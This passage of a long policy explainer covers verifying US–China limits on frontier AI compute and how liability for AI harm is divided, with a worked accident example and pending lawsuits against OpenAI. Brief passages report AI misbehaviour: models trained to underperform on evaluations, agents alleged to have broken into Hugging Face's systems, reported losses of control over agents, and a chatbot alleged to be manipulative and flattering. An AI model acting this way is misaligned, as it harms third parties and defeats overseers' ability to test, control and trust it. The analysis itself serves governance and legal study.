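| Chip sales records | Chips that never reach a declared site | Smuggled chips and older ones with unknown owners | Moderate | Partly |
| Features in or beside chips | A chip's location, or undeclared work on it | Chips outside the scheme; skilled tampering | Low for location, high for records of work | Some features and pilots |
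| Shared evaluations | Dangerous abilities in a submitted model | Withheld models; abilities the test doesn't reveal | High without confidential computing | Small pilots |

A verifier would start from declarations in which each state lists its large data centres, their owners and the number of chips in each, and later reports what the chips were used for. These declarations help even if a state may be lying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to prove that a secret project doesn't exist, but the number of chips is finite. Each chip the verifier can account for is therefore one fewer that could be in use on a secret project.

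The accounting would have to be very accurate, though. If a country declares a million chips and the verifier can account for 99% of their time, the remaining 1% is 3.65 million chip-days a year, which is more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible now, although they need a lot of staff and can't be continuous. Inspectors could also study a data centre's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to check that it has no hidden rooms.

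Satellite images and energy records can help states find sites that another state hasn't declared. States can take satellite images without permission, but they usually need the utility's cooperation to get electricity records. Those records are also ambiguous: a steady load of 10 megawatts could be a data centre, a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their 10-megawatt limit for satellites is based on a single open study. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

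A verifier could also use sales records to count chips as they leave the factory and follow each one to a declared data centre. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because distributed training lets many small sites together do the work of a large one. China would have to open its own chip factories to the same checks.

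Chips that companies have already sold are the weak point. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A secret run with 30,000 chips would use only 3% of those.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is actively hiding its chips, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, though the larger sites would be difficult to conceal. A government might therefore hide the 30,000-chip run underground or beside a steelworks, even though the run is easy to notice when a company builds openly.

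### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't show what they compute. A rack that is training a forbidden model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions.

The least intrusive electronic check verifies only a chip's location. The chip answers messages from trusted servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as new but not invasive, and suggests using export controls to test methods that could later support a treaty. The method's weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret key identifying a chip could make that chip appear to be somewhere else.

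Chips could also keep signed records of the work they do. Some already have secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run, and confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would withstand attacks by a determined government. They cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such technologies from Intel and AMD in 2024.

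Separate devices are easier to trust because both states can inspect their designs. Engineers can also attach some of these devices to existing machines. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, while a power sensor shows how hard the chips are working. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where the whole data centre connects to the outside world, so that the verifier wouldn't have to trust the chips.

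With these records, the verifier could rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. If the declared work is genuine and would have taken nearly all of the chips' time, the chips could have done little else. But researchers haven't solved every step. A prover might fabricate results that pass the rerun, and power readings are too imprecise to reveal a small share of undeclared work.

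Engineers have started to build parts of this. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot for rerunning work on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a testbed at Lucid Computing, a start-up, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo builds these tools, so it can be expected to express confidence in them. Checking a data centre with 30,000 chips while a government tries to deceive the people monitoring it would also be much harder than these tests on a few racks.

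A treaty that limits what models can do, as well as how much computing goes into them, also needs shared evaluations. Harack and colleagues suggest running them in a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. The developer brings the model, the verifier brings the test questions, and neither sees the other's files. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, leaves the building. The developer also has to show that it brought the right model, which it does with a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a file. Others can use the string later to confirm that the file is the same one.

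Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with two willing partners, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-resourced state.

A secure test can still be a poor one. The *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt dangerous AI development, still describes measuring what frontier models can do as a difficult problem. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Such a proof would show both governments that a test had taken place, but they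 would still have to agree that the test was good.

States would also need people with the authority to agree. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that many Chinese agencies have an interest in the subject, but that Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier AI risks.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts nuclear material. Governments declare how much they have and where it is, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. They also use cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Small amounts matter because the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala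 University.

Routine nuclear inspections cover declared sites. States that have accepted an additional protocol must also admit inspectors to certain other places, usually with 24 hours' notice. If a state refuses, others may presume it is hiding a violation. The IAEA can't punish anyone, but its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, as it did in 1993 after North Korea kept inspectors out of two suspected waste sites. North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006. The procedure would be even weaker for AI, because the United States and China could each veto sanctions against itself.

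The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors, who check declared chemicals and the plants that make or use them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the organisation's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

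The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host of a challenge inspection protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. This is sensible when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but in a data centre they would need to examine the computers. The host may also have more than four days before it has to let inspectors inside the site. It is hard to clean a chemical plant in that time, but an engineer can delete an AI model in minutes.

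A closer precedent for Washington and Beijing might be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's factories. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that in past arms agreements, the number of parties best predicted who did the inspecting. They recommend starting with bilateral oversight and preparing multilateral institutions for later.

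The missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent measurement that could reveal possible harm in advance. Chips, like uranium, are physical, countable and hard to make, but no detector can show whether the model on a hard drive would help someone make a pathogen.

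AI models also differ from plutonium in that they can be copied. An inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original is still there, whereas a theft of plutonium leaves the accounts short. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Espionage, secret sites, copied weights and cost

The risk of espionage is probably the hardest objection for governments to overcome. Daley argues that solving one part of the problem can make another part worse. Giving the verifier more access provides more assurance but also exposes more secrets. Better AI makes this harder because a verifier can use it to extract more from the data it receives, including information it was never meant to learn.

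Supporters reply that confidential computing and the neutral data centre would limit what leaves the prover's control. This answer works better for companies than for armed forces. Harack and colleagues suggest letting a state keep the location of monitored military chips secret, but they expect that even five years of serious effort would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons. A treaty may have to leave weapons out, as the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests.

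Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff may be more useful than satellites for detecting secret sites. Baker and colleagues recommend both, because a large project is hard to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting those at Microsoft, and a project also needs people to build the data centre and install the chips. However, a government could choose a small, loyal team, and the team can shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

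*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that monitoring declared chips is useful even if some small data centres stay secret, because the largest ones will almost certainly be known. How much this reassures other states depends on the treaty. A state with 10,000 hidden chips would need 289 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival allowed to use a million declared chips could match it in three days, but if the treaty bans such runs, only the cheating state would have the model. An agreement to give warning can therefore work despite far more uncertainty than a ban can.

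The objection about copied weights has fewer answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model inside one well-guarded data centre and monitoring everything it does. That could work only if nobody has released or stolen the model. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will hold forever, and see verification as a way to monitor the newest abilities while governments prepare defences.

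The cost of checking compliance depends mostly on whether states have to replace chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion. At the same price of $30,000 per chip, replacing all 20.2 million would cost about $600 billion. Attaching sensors should be much cheaper, though accurate results might require one device for every chip. Using one device per rack would cost less but produce larger errors.

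### How long a working system would take

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once if governments let them in, but the more technical methods would take longer. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They estimate that one such design could be ready to add to existing chips in less than two years, and that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. New features inside chips would take several years, since manufacturers would have to design them and then produce enough chips to matter.

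Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't run a complete system for verifying rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They also say that implementation would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale checks. These estimates are not independent of one another, because Aaron Scher of MIRI worked on both the Harack report and his paper with Thiergart. MIRI wants an agreement, which gives it some reason to hope that verification will work, although both papers openly discuss what remains unsolved.

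The effort these estimates assume has barely begun. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In October, however, President Trump rejected working with China on AI safety.

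Researchers in both countries have continued their work. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, called for joint research that both sides could trust and more testing of verification methods. Meanwhile, the two governments could exchange lists of their largest data centres, let inspectors count the chips there, and give notice of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. These measures require no new devices, but they would miss a well-hidden site and most post-training.

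## How liability for AI harm can be divided

Inspections may prevent some harm, but they don't compensate people an AI system has already injured. Liability law provides for compensation, and it also gives companies a reason to be careful where no inspector checks. Legal systems divide the cost of harm in several ways, and a hypothetical accident shows how they differ.

A property company manages the heating in 200 blocks of flats. It has built a maintenance assistant, on a frontier model rented from a developer, that reads alarm messages and decides which ones need an engineer. The assistant closes a carbon monoxide warning as a duplicate, and the gas leaves a tenant's overnight guest with brain damage and $3 million in losses. She has no contract with the developer or with the property company, which is the deployer.

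### What the injured guest would have to prove

To win in negligence, the guest must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. One test of reasonable care, put into a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100 a year, the expected harm is $30,000 a year. If the property company could have prevented the accident by paying someone $10,000 a year to read every gas alarm, it was careless not to do so. If that would have cost $50,000 a year, the company acted reasonably and the guest gets nothing from the company.

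The developer is harder to hold liable. It can reply that it supplied a general-purpose model, warned customers not to rely on it for safety decisions, and could not have foreseen this use. Even if its testing was poor, the guest has to show that better testing would have prevented this particular error. An expert might run the same message through the model again and get the right answer 999 times out of 1,000, and nobody may be able to explain the failure. The developer also has most of the relevant records.

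Under product liability, the guest has to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The first obstacle is that a court may regard a rented model as a service rather than a product. The second is that every model makes mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which raises many of the same questions as a negligence claim.

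Strict liability can also apply without any defect. The guest would then have to prove only that the model caused her injury, though she might be unable to do so if a faulty sensor had garbled the message. Lawmakers must decide whether to hold strictly liable the developer, which can improve the model for everyone, or the property company, which chose to leave gas alarms to an AI assistant.

| | What the guest must prove, besides her loss | Where her claim is likeliest to fail |
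|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness and cause | What a careful developer would have done, and whether it would have prevented the error |
| Product liability | A defective product and cause | Whether the model is a product, and whether one error shows a defect |
| Strict liability without defect | Cause | Whether the model or something else caused the accident |

Courts could also make negligence easier to prove. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan recommends borrowing a malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under it, a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or clearly fell short of what people may legitimately expect. A model that dismissed a carbon monoxide alarm would probably qualify, but one that wrote a subtly wrong summary of a patient's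 notes might not.

If both companies are responsible, many legal systems make them jointly and severally liable. The guest can then collect the full $3 million from either one, and the companies can argue afterwards about their shares. Their contract may already set those shares, often in the developer's favour.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Either company could probably pay $3 million, but no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The developer could remove the risk completely for $200 million.

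| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion | 0 |
| Developer's expected payment | 0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million | 0 |
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | $200 million |
| Total expected cost to the developer | $50 million | $200 million |
| Total expected cost to society | $1 billion | $200 million |

The precaution is worth $800 million to society on average, but a developer that considered only its own costs would save $150 million by skipping it. Skipping it is plainly negligent by Hand's formula, yet replacing negligence with strict liability would not change the developer's incentive, because under either rule a court can't collect more than the developer has. On these figures, only a developer with more than $200 billion in assets would save money by taking the precaution.

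*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) calls this the judgment-proof problem and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The calculation leaves out conscience, criminal law and regulators, all of which might lead a developer to buy the precaution anyway. It also leaves out competition, which discourages the purchase because a developer that spends money and computing power on safety may fall behind one that doesn't.

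A government could require the developer to carry, say, $200 billion of insurance, for which a fair premium would be $200 million. If the insurer waived the premium when the developer took the precaution, the developer would save $200 million on top of its own expected payment of $50 million, so the precaution would be worth its price. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the precaution was in place, it would charge $200 million either way, and the precaution would again save the developer only $50 million. Compulsory insurance therefore improves safety only if somebody can check what the developer is doing.

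Insurers might also refuse to sell that much cover. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and insurers have long records of hurricanes. Insurers also depend on accidents happening separately, and boilers in different cities, for example, rarely fail on the same night. Clyde & Co, a law firm that advises insurers, warns in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) that a defect in one widely used AI model could affect thousands of users at once.

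A cap on liability makes a risk easier to insure, but a cap of $10 billion would cut this developer's expected payment to $10 million and weaken its incentive further. The United States caps liability for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all the reactor operators contribute to a shared fund. The operators' liability ends when that money runs out, at roughly $16 billion. A cap is easier to defend for reactors than it would be for AI, because federal inspectors check the plants and can shut them down.

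### Making rival developers share the cost

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. He bases the idea on the funds that American insurers use to pay a failed insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was.

Suppose the other developers have $450 billion between them. Their expected payment for a catastrophe caused by the first developer is then $450 million. The first developer still saves only $50 million by taking the precaution, but its rivals would save money by covering the $150 million shortfall or pressing it to act. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and audits, share tools that make models safer, and set up a mutual insurance fund. Victims would still bear half of the trillion dollars.

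The obvious objection is that a company may take more risks if others will pay for the harm, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. But he worries that bankrupting a company could disrupt valuable safety work or pass its staff and assets to less scrupulous owners. He therefore also considers making the rivals pay earlier and treating their payments as loans. He adds that moral hazard already exists, since the public bears any costs that a bankrupt company can't pay.

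Measuring risk looks like a bigger difficulty. Friedman suggests estimating it from computing power, the number of parameters and revenue from AI, but these mostly measure size, so a careful developer and a reckless one of the same size would owe the same share. Developers would also have to let their closest competitors see enough of their work to judge its safety, and the scheme would need an exemption from antitrust law if courts saw such cooperation as a cartel. As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

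### Two model bills for American states

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims would still have to prove that a model was defective. To decide this, courts would have to consider the developer's testing and security, and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. An override button that nobody could use in practice would not be enough to protect the developer from liability.

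The product bill would help the injured guest most with evidence. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and if records were missing, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. The developer would be jointly liable with the property company unless the developer could prove that somebody else had altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) would not count as such an alteration. The bill would not settle whether one closed alarm shows a defect.

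The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability on developers for the worst accidents. It classifies the development of frontier models as abnormally dangerous, a category that American courts have long applied to blasting with explosives. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill would apply to harm from a frontier model that reached any of these levels:

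- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deployers would be exempt from the catastrophe liability rules but still subject to other laws. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability costs to customers.

The bill adds up all the deaths caused by one developer's models over twelve months, so separate suicides or cases of bad medical advice could together count as a catastrophe. After 99 deaths, each family would have to rely on negligence or product liability, but one more would bring all 100 deaths under strict liability. To use strict liability, a family might have to prove that the developer's models also caused 99 other deaths it knew nothing about.

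A bigger gap is that the catastrophe bill doesn't require insurance or create a shared fund. The bill removes the need to prove fault in the cases where the developer is most likely to run out of money. In the worked example, the developer's expected payment would still be $50 million. If several developers had contributed to the model, all of them would be liable, which would make some more money available for compensation. But if one developer had trained the model from scratch, no other developer would share the liability.

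### Innovation and open-weight models

Opponents of strict liability argue that it could keep useful models off the market. For example, a model might be worth $10 billion to the public and earn its developer $1 billion, but cause $2 billion in expected harm even when the developer takes every reasonable precaution. Releasing it would benefit society, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing, so it would release the model and the victims would bear the losses. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer.

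The figures are invented, and the wider benefits are hard to measure. Under this argument, the victims would also subsidise everyone else. A government that thought the model valuable could compensate them from public funds, at a cost of $2 billion, and everyone would know who was paying. Legislators seldom choose to do this, which may explain why the victims tend to bear the burden.

Strict liability is hardest on developers that publish model weights. They may earn almost nothing from other people's copies, yet they would be liable for harm those copies caused. The catastrophe bill would make them liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, even if a stranger had modified the model. Insurers would struggle to price that risk, and a cautious developer would probably stop publishing its most capable models, leaving companies that sell access to closed models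 with fewer competitors.

Supporters can reply that a developer chooses to make a release it can't reverse, and that the bill applies only to very capable models and very large harms. The bill even seems gentler on open-weight developers in one respect, since its special rule for them has a five-year limit and requires that the harm be foreseeable, while its general rule has neither restriction. But the draft doesn't make clear whether the special rule replaces the general one. Discouraging publication may well be right for models that could help someone make a pathogen. For less dangerous models, negligence seems a better fit because it lets a court weigh the benefits of openness against the harm.

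### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for danger

Ramakrishnan also argues that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. If a developer's tests reveal something alarming, a victim's lawyers can use the results to show a jury that the developer knew of the danger, evidence that wouldn't exist if it had never tested. This matters a great deal for frontier AI because governments rely on developers for much of what they know about its dangers.

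The lawsuits of autumn 2026 fit this prediction. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that states suing OpenAI in October cited the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI then answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Companies under investigation often behave this way, so this doesn't prove Ramakrishnan right. Still, other developers will have noticed that states used OpenAI's published admissions against it.

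The product bill's rule on missing records is a partial remedy because it gives developers a reason to keep evidence. The court also considers how thorough the testing was, so doing none would count against a developer. But a developer could keep perfect records of tests it designed to find nothing. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that regulators or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

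American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's air crash reports in suits for damages, although they can still gather the underlying facts themselves. Governments could protect AI incident reports in a similar way. Developers would then have less to lose by reporting candidly, and victims could still sue.

### The law in Europe, Britain and China

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so a model released in November could stay under the 1985 directive until its developer substantially modified it.

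The injured guest would do fairly well under the new rules. She could claim against the property company as the maker of the assistant and against the developer as the maker of a defective component. As Clyde & Co explain, she would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But the directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence. The court can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she showed they were likely.

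Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not for purely financial losses or damage to business property. Clyde & Co give the example of a retailer that loses millions because an AI system underestimates demand before Christmas. That retailer would have to rely on its contract. A developer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. This defence may often matter for frontier models, whose developers regularly discover unexpected behaviour. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

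In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. Victims whose losses fall outside product liability therefore depend on 27 different national laws.

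Britain has decided, for now, that it needs no special law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, published a statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) stresses that this guidance does not bind courts. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes, with negligence as the main fallback. English product liability probably covers a smart fridge with AI inside but not a stand-alone AI system, so the guest would probably have to prove negligence. Her claim against the developer looks weak, because the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply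 chain, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports.

China has no general statute on AI liability either. Its Civil Code makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but requires fault for most other claims. In a case that became public in January 2026, a chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised compensation if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to show fault. It held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, and dismissed the claim because the company had taken reasonable care. A court might be stricter about a physical injury, but the guest could not be sure of that.

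### American state law and federal pre-emption

In the United States, most liability law is state law made by judges. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas in its output. The ruling came early in the case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

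Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The section would stop the property company from blaming its assistant, but the guest would still have to prove the rest of her case.

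Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could change this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace many of them, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. No general federal override was in force in early December 2026. If Congress passes one, victims will need to know whether it affects only statutes written for AI or also the ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

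US senators proposed opposite approaches in 2025. The AI LEAD Act would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems under federal law. The RISE Act would protect developers from some claims if they publish information about their models.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Most of the pending cases that could clarify American law concern OpenAI. The plaintiffs' claims are still allegations.

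| Filed | Plaintiff and court | Main legal theories |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Florida, in state court | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance |
| 29 September 2026 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), San Francisco Superior Court | California's computer-crime law |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight other states, each in its own courts | Deceptive claims about safety, misuse of children's data |
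| 16 November 2026 | California, San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair business practices, public nuisance |
| 2026 | 38 suits over a shooting in Canada, US federal court | Failure to warn the police |

California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants civil penalties, an injunction and an order to remove the danger.

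A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. California has used the theory before, most notably to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. It suits a case like this because the state doesn't have to show that any one victim lost much money. OpenAI could argue that a brief break-in at one company, which it has since addressed, is not a continuing danger to the public. California would presumably respond by pointing to the other incidents.

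The earlier suit by LASST, a legal non-profit, alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on the new section of the Civil Code to stop OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defence, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The section does rule out that defence, but it may not be enough, because LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the company says it learned of the attack only afterwards. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue over an attack on somebody else's computers.

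Florida's suit is the broadest. Its ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which would matter if the company could not pay. The eight states that sued in October rely mainly on consumer-protection law, arguing that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. This claim is easier to prove than a product defect because the states can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal warnings. Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents.

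Families and users have also sued over suicides and mental illness. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in one group of cases claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and excessively flattering. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, filed more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These plaintiffs have an advantage over the guest in the invented case because they are challenging a design that OpenAI chose for all its users, so they don't need to explain a single unpredictable error. It will be harder to prove that the chatbot caused a death when the person was already ill or in distress.

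The largest group of federal cases concerns the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI's staff had reviewed and banned the attacker's account months earlier but did not tell the police. CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege some employees recommended a warning and company leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold for contacting the police at the time but would under its revised criteria.

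American law doesn't usually require people to prevent crimes by others. But in 1976, California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* that a psychotherapist who should recognise that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The plaintiffs need the court to accept a similar duty for a company that reads a user's messages and judges them dangerous. They must also show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack. A drawback of a broad duty is that companies would have reason to report ambiguous conversations, including fiction, to protect themselves.

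In a separate federal case over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If courts accepted that defence broadly, it could block many claims about what chatbots tell people, whichever type of liability the victims relied on. It would help much less against claims about agents that break into computers.

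## Liability when the harm crosses a border

Suppose the carbon monoxide accident happens in Seville in 2027. The injured guest lives in Spain, the property company that uses the heating assistant is in London, and the developer of the underlying model is in San Francisco. She still has $3 million in losses and has to prove her case, but she also needs a court that will hear it. That court has to decide which country's law applies, and if she wins, she has to collect from companies whose assets are abroad.

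### Which court can hear the claim

Spanish courts, like those of many countries, can hear a claim against a foreign company over an injury on their territory. The guest could instead sue the property company in England or the developer in California. Her choice could greatly affect how much she recovers.

The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims sued in California, where the developer is based. One family, suing over a 12-year-old girl who survived with a brain injury, first filed in British Columbia but soon withdrew and refiled in California. *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026) gives their lawyer's reasons. Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$475,000, and its largest punitive award so far is C$1.5 million. British Columbia's wrongful death law mostly compensates for lost income, so the parents of a dead child can recover almost nothing. California generally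 has no cap on damages for pain and suffering, and it lets families claim for the loss of a relative's love and companionship.

An American judge can decline a case if a foreign court is clearly more suitable, under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*. OpenAI asked for this in the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits in September 2026. It argued that the victims, the police, the mental-health providers and much of the evidence on causation were in British Columbia (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone who had reviewed the attacker's account worked in California (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI also argued that the province's interest in the case "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass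 shooting lawsuits*, 2026). That argument looks weaker now that the province's government is among the plaintiffs in California.

In Ontario, OpenAI argued the opposite. When Canadian news publishers sued it there over copyright, it said the case belonged in an American court. The province's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Copyright and a shooting raise different issues, and any defendant's lawyers will look for the most favourable court. But victims also have to pay lawyers to argue over where the case will be heard before any court considers what happened to them.

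American judges have sent claims over much larger disasters to foreign courts. The gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, and in 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the resulting claims to India. Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the plant, settled there in 1989 for $470 million.

The guest might also sue the property company in Spain and the developer in California, and the two courts could disagree about what caused her injury. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, which prepares treaties on cross-border disputes, has draft rules for coordinating such cases. EAPIL's *HCCH Public Consultation on Parallel Proceedings and Related Actions Draft Text* (2025) describes them as provisions for a possible convention, so she cannot rely on them yet.

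### Whose law applies

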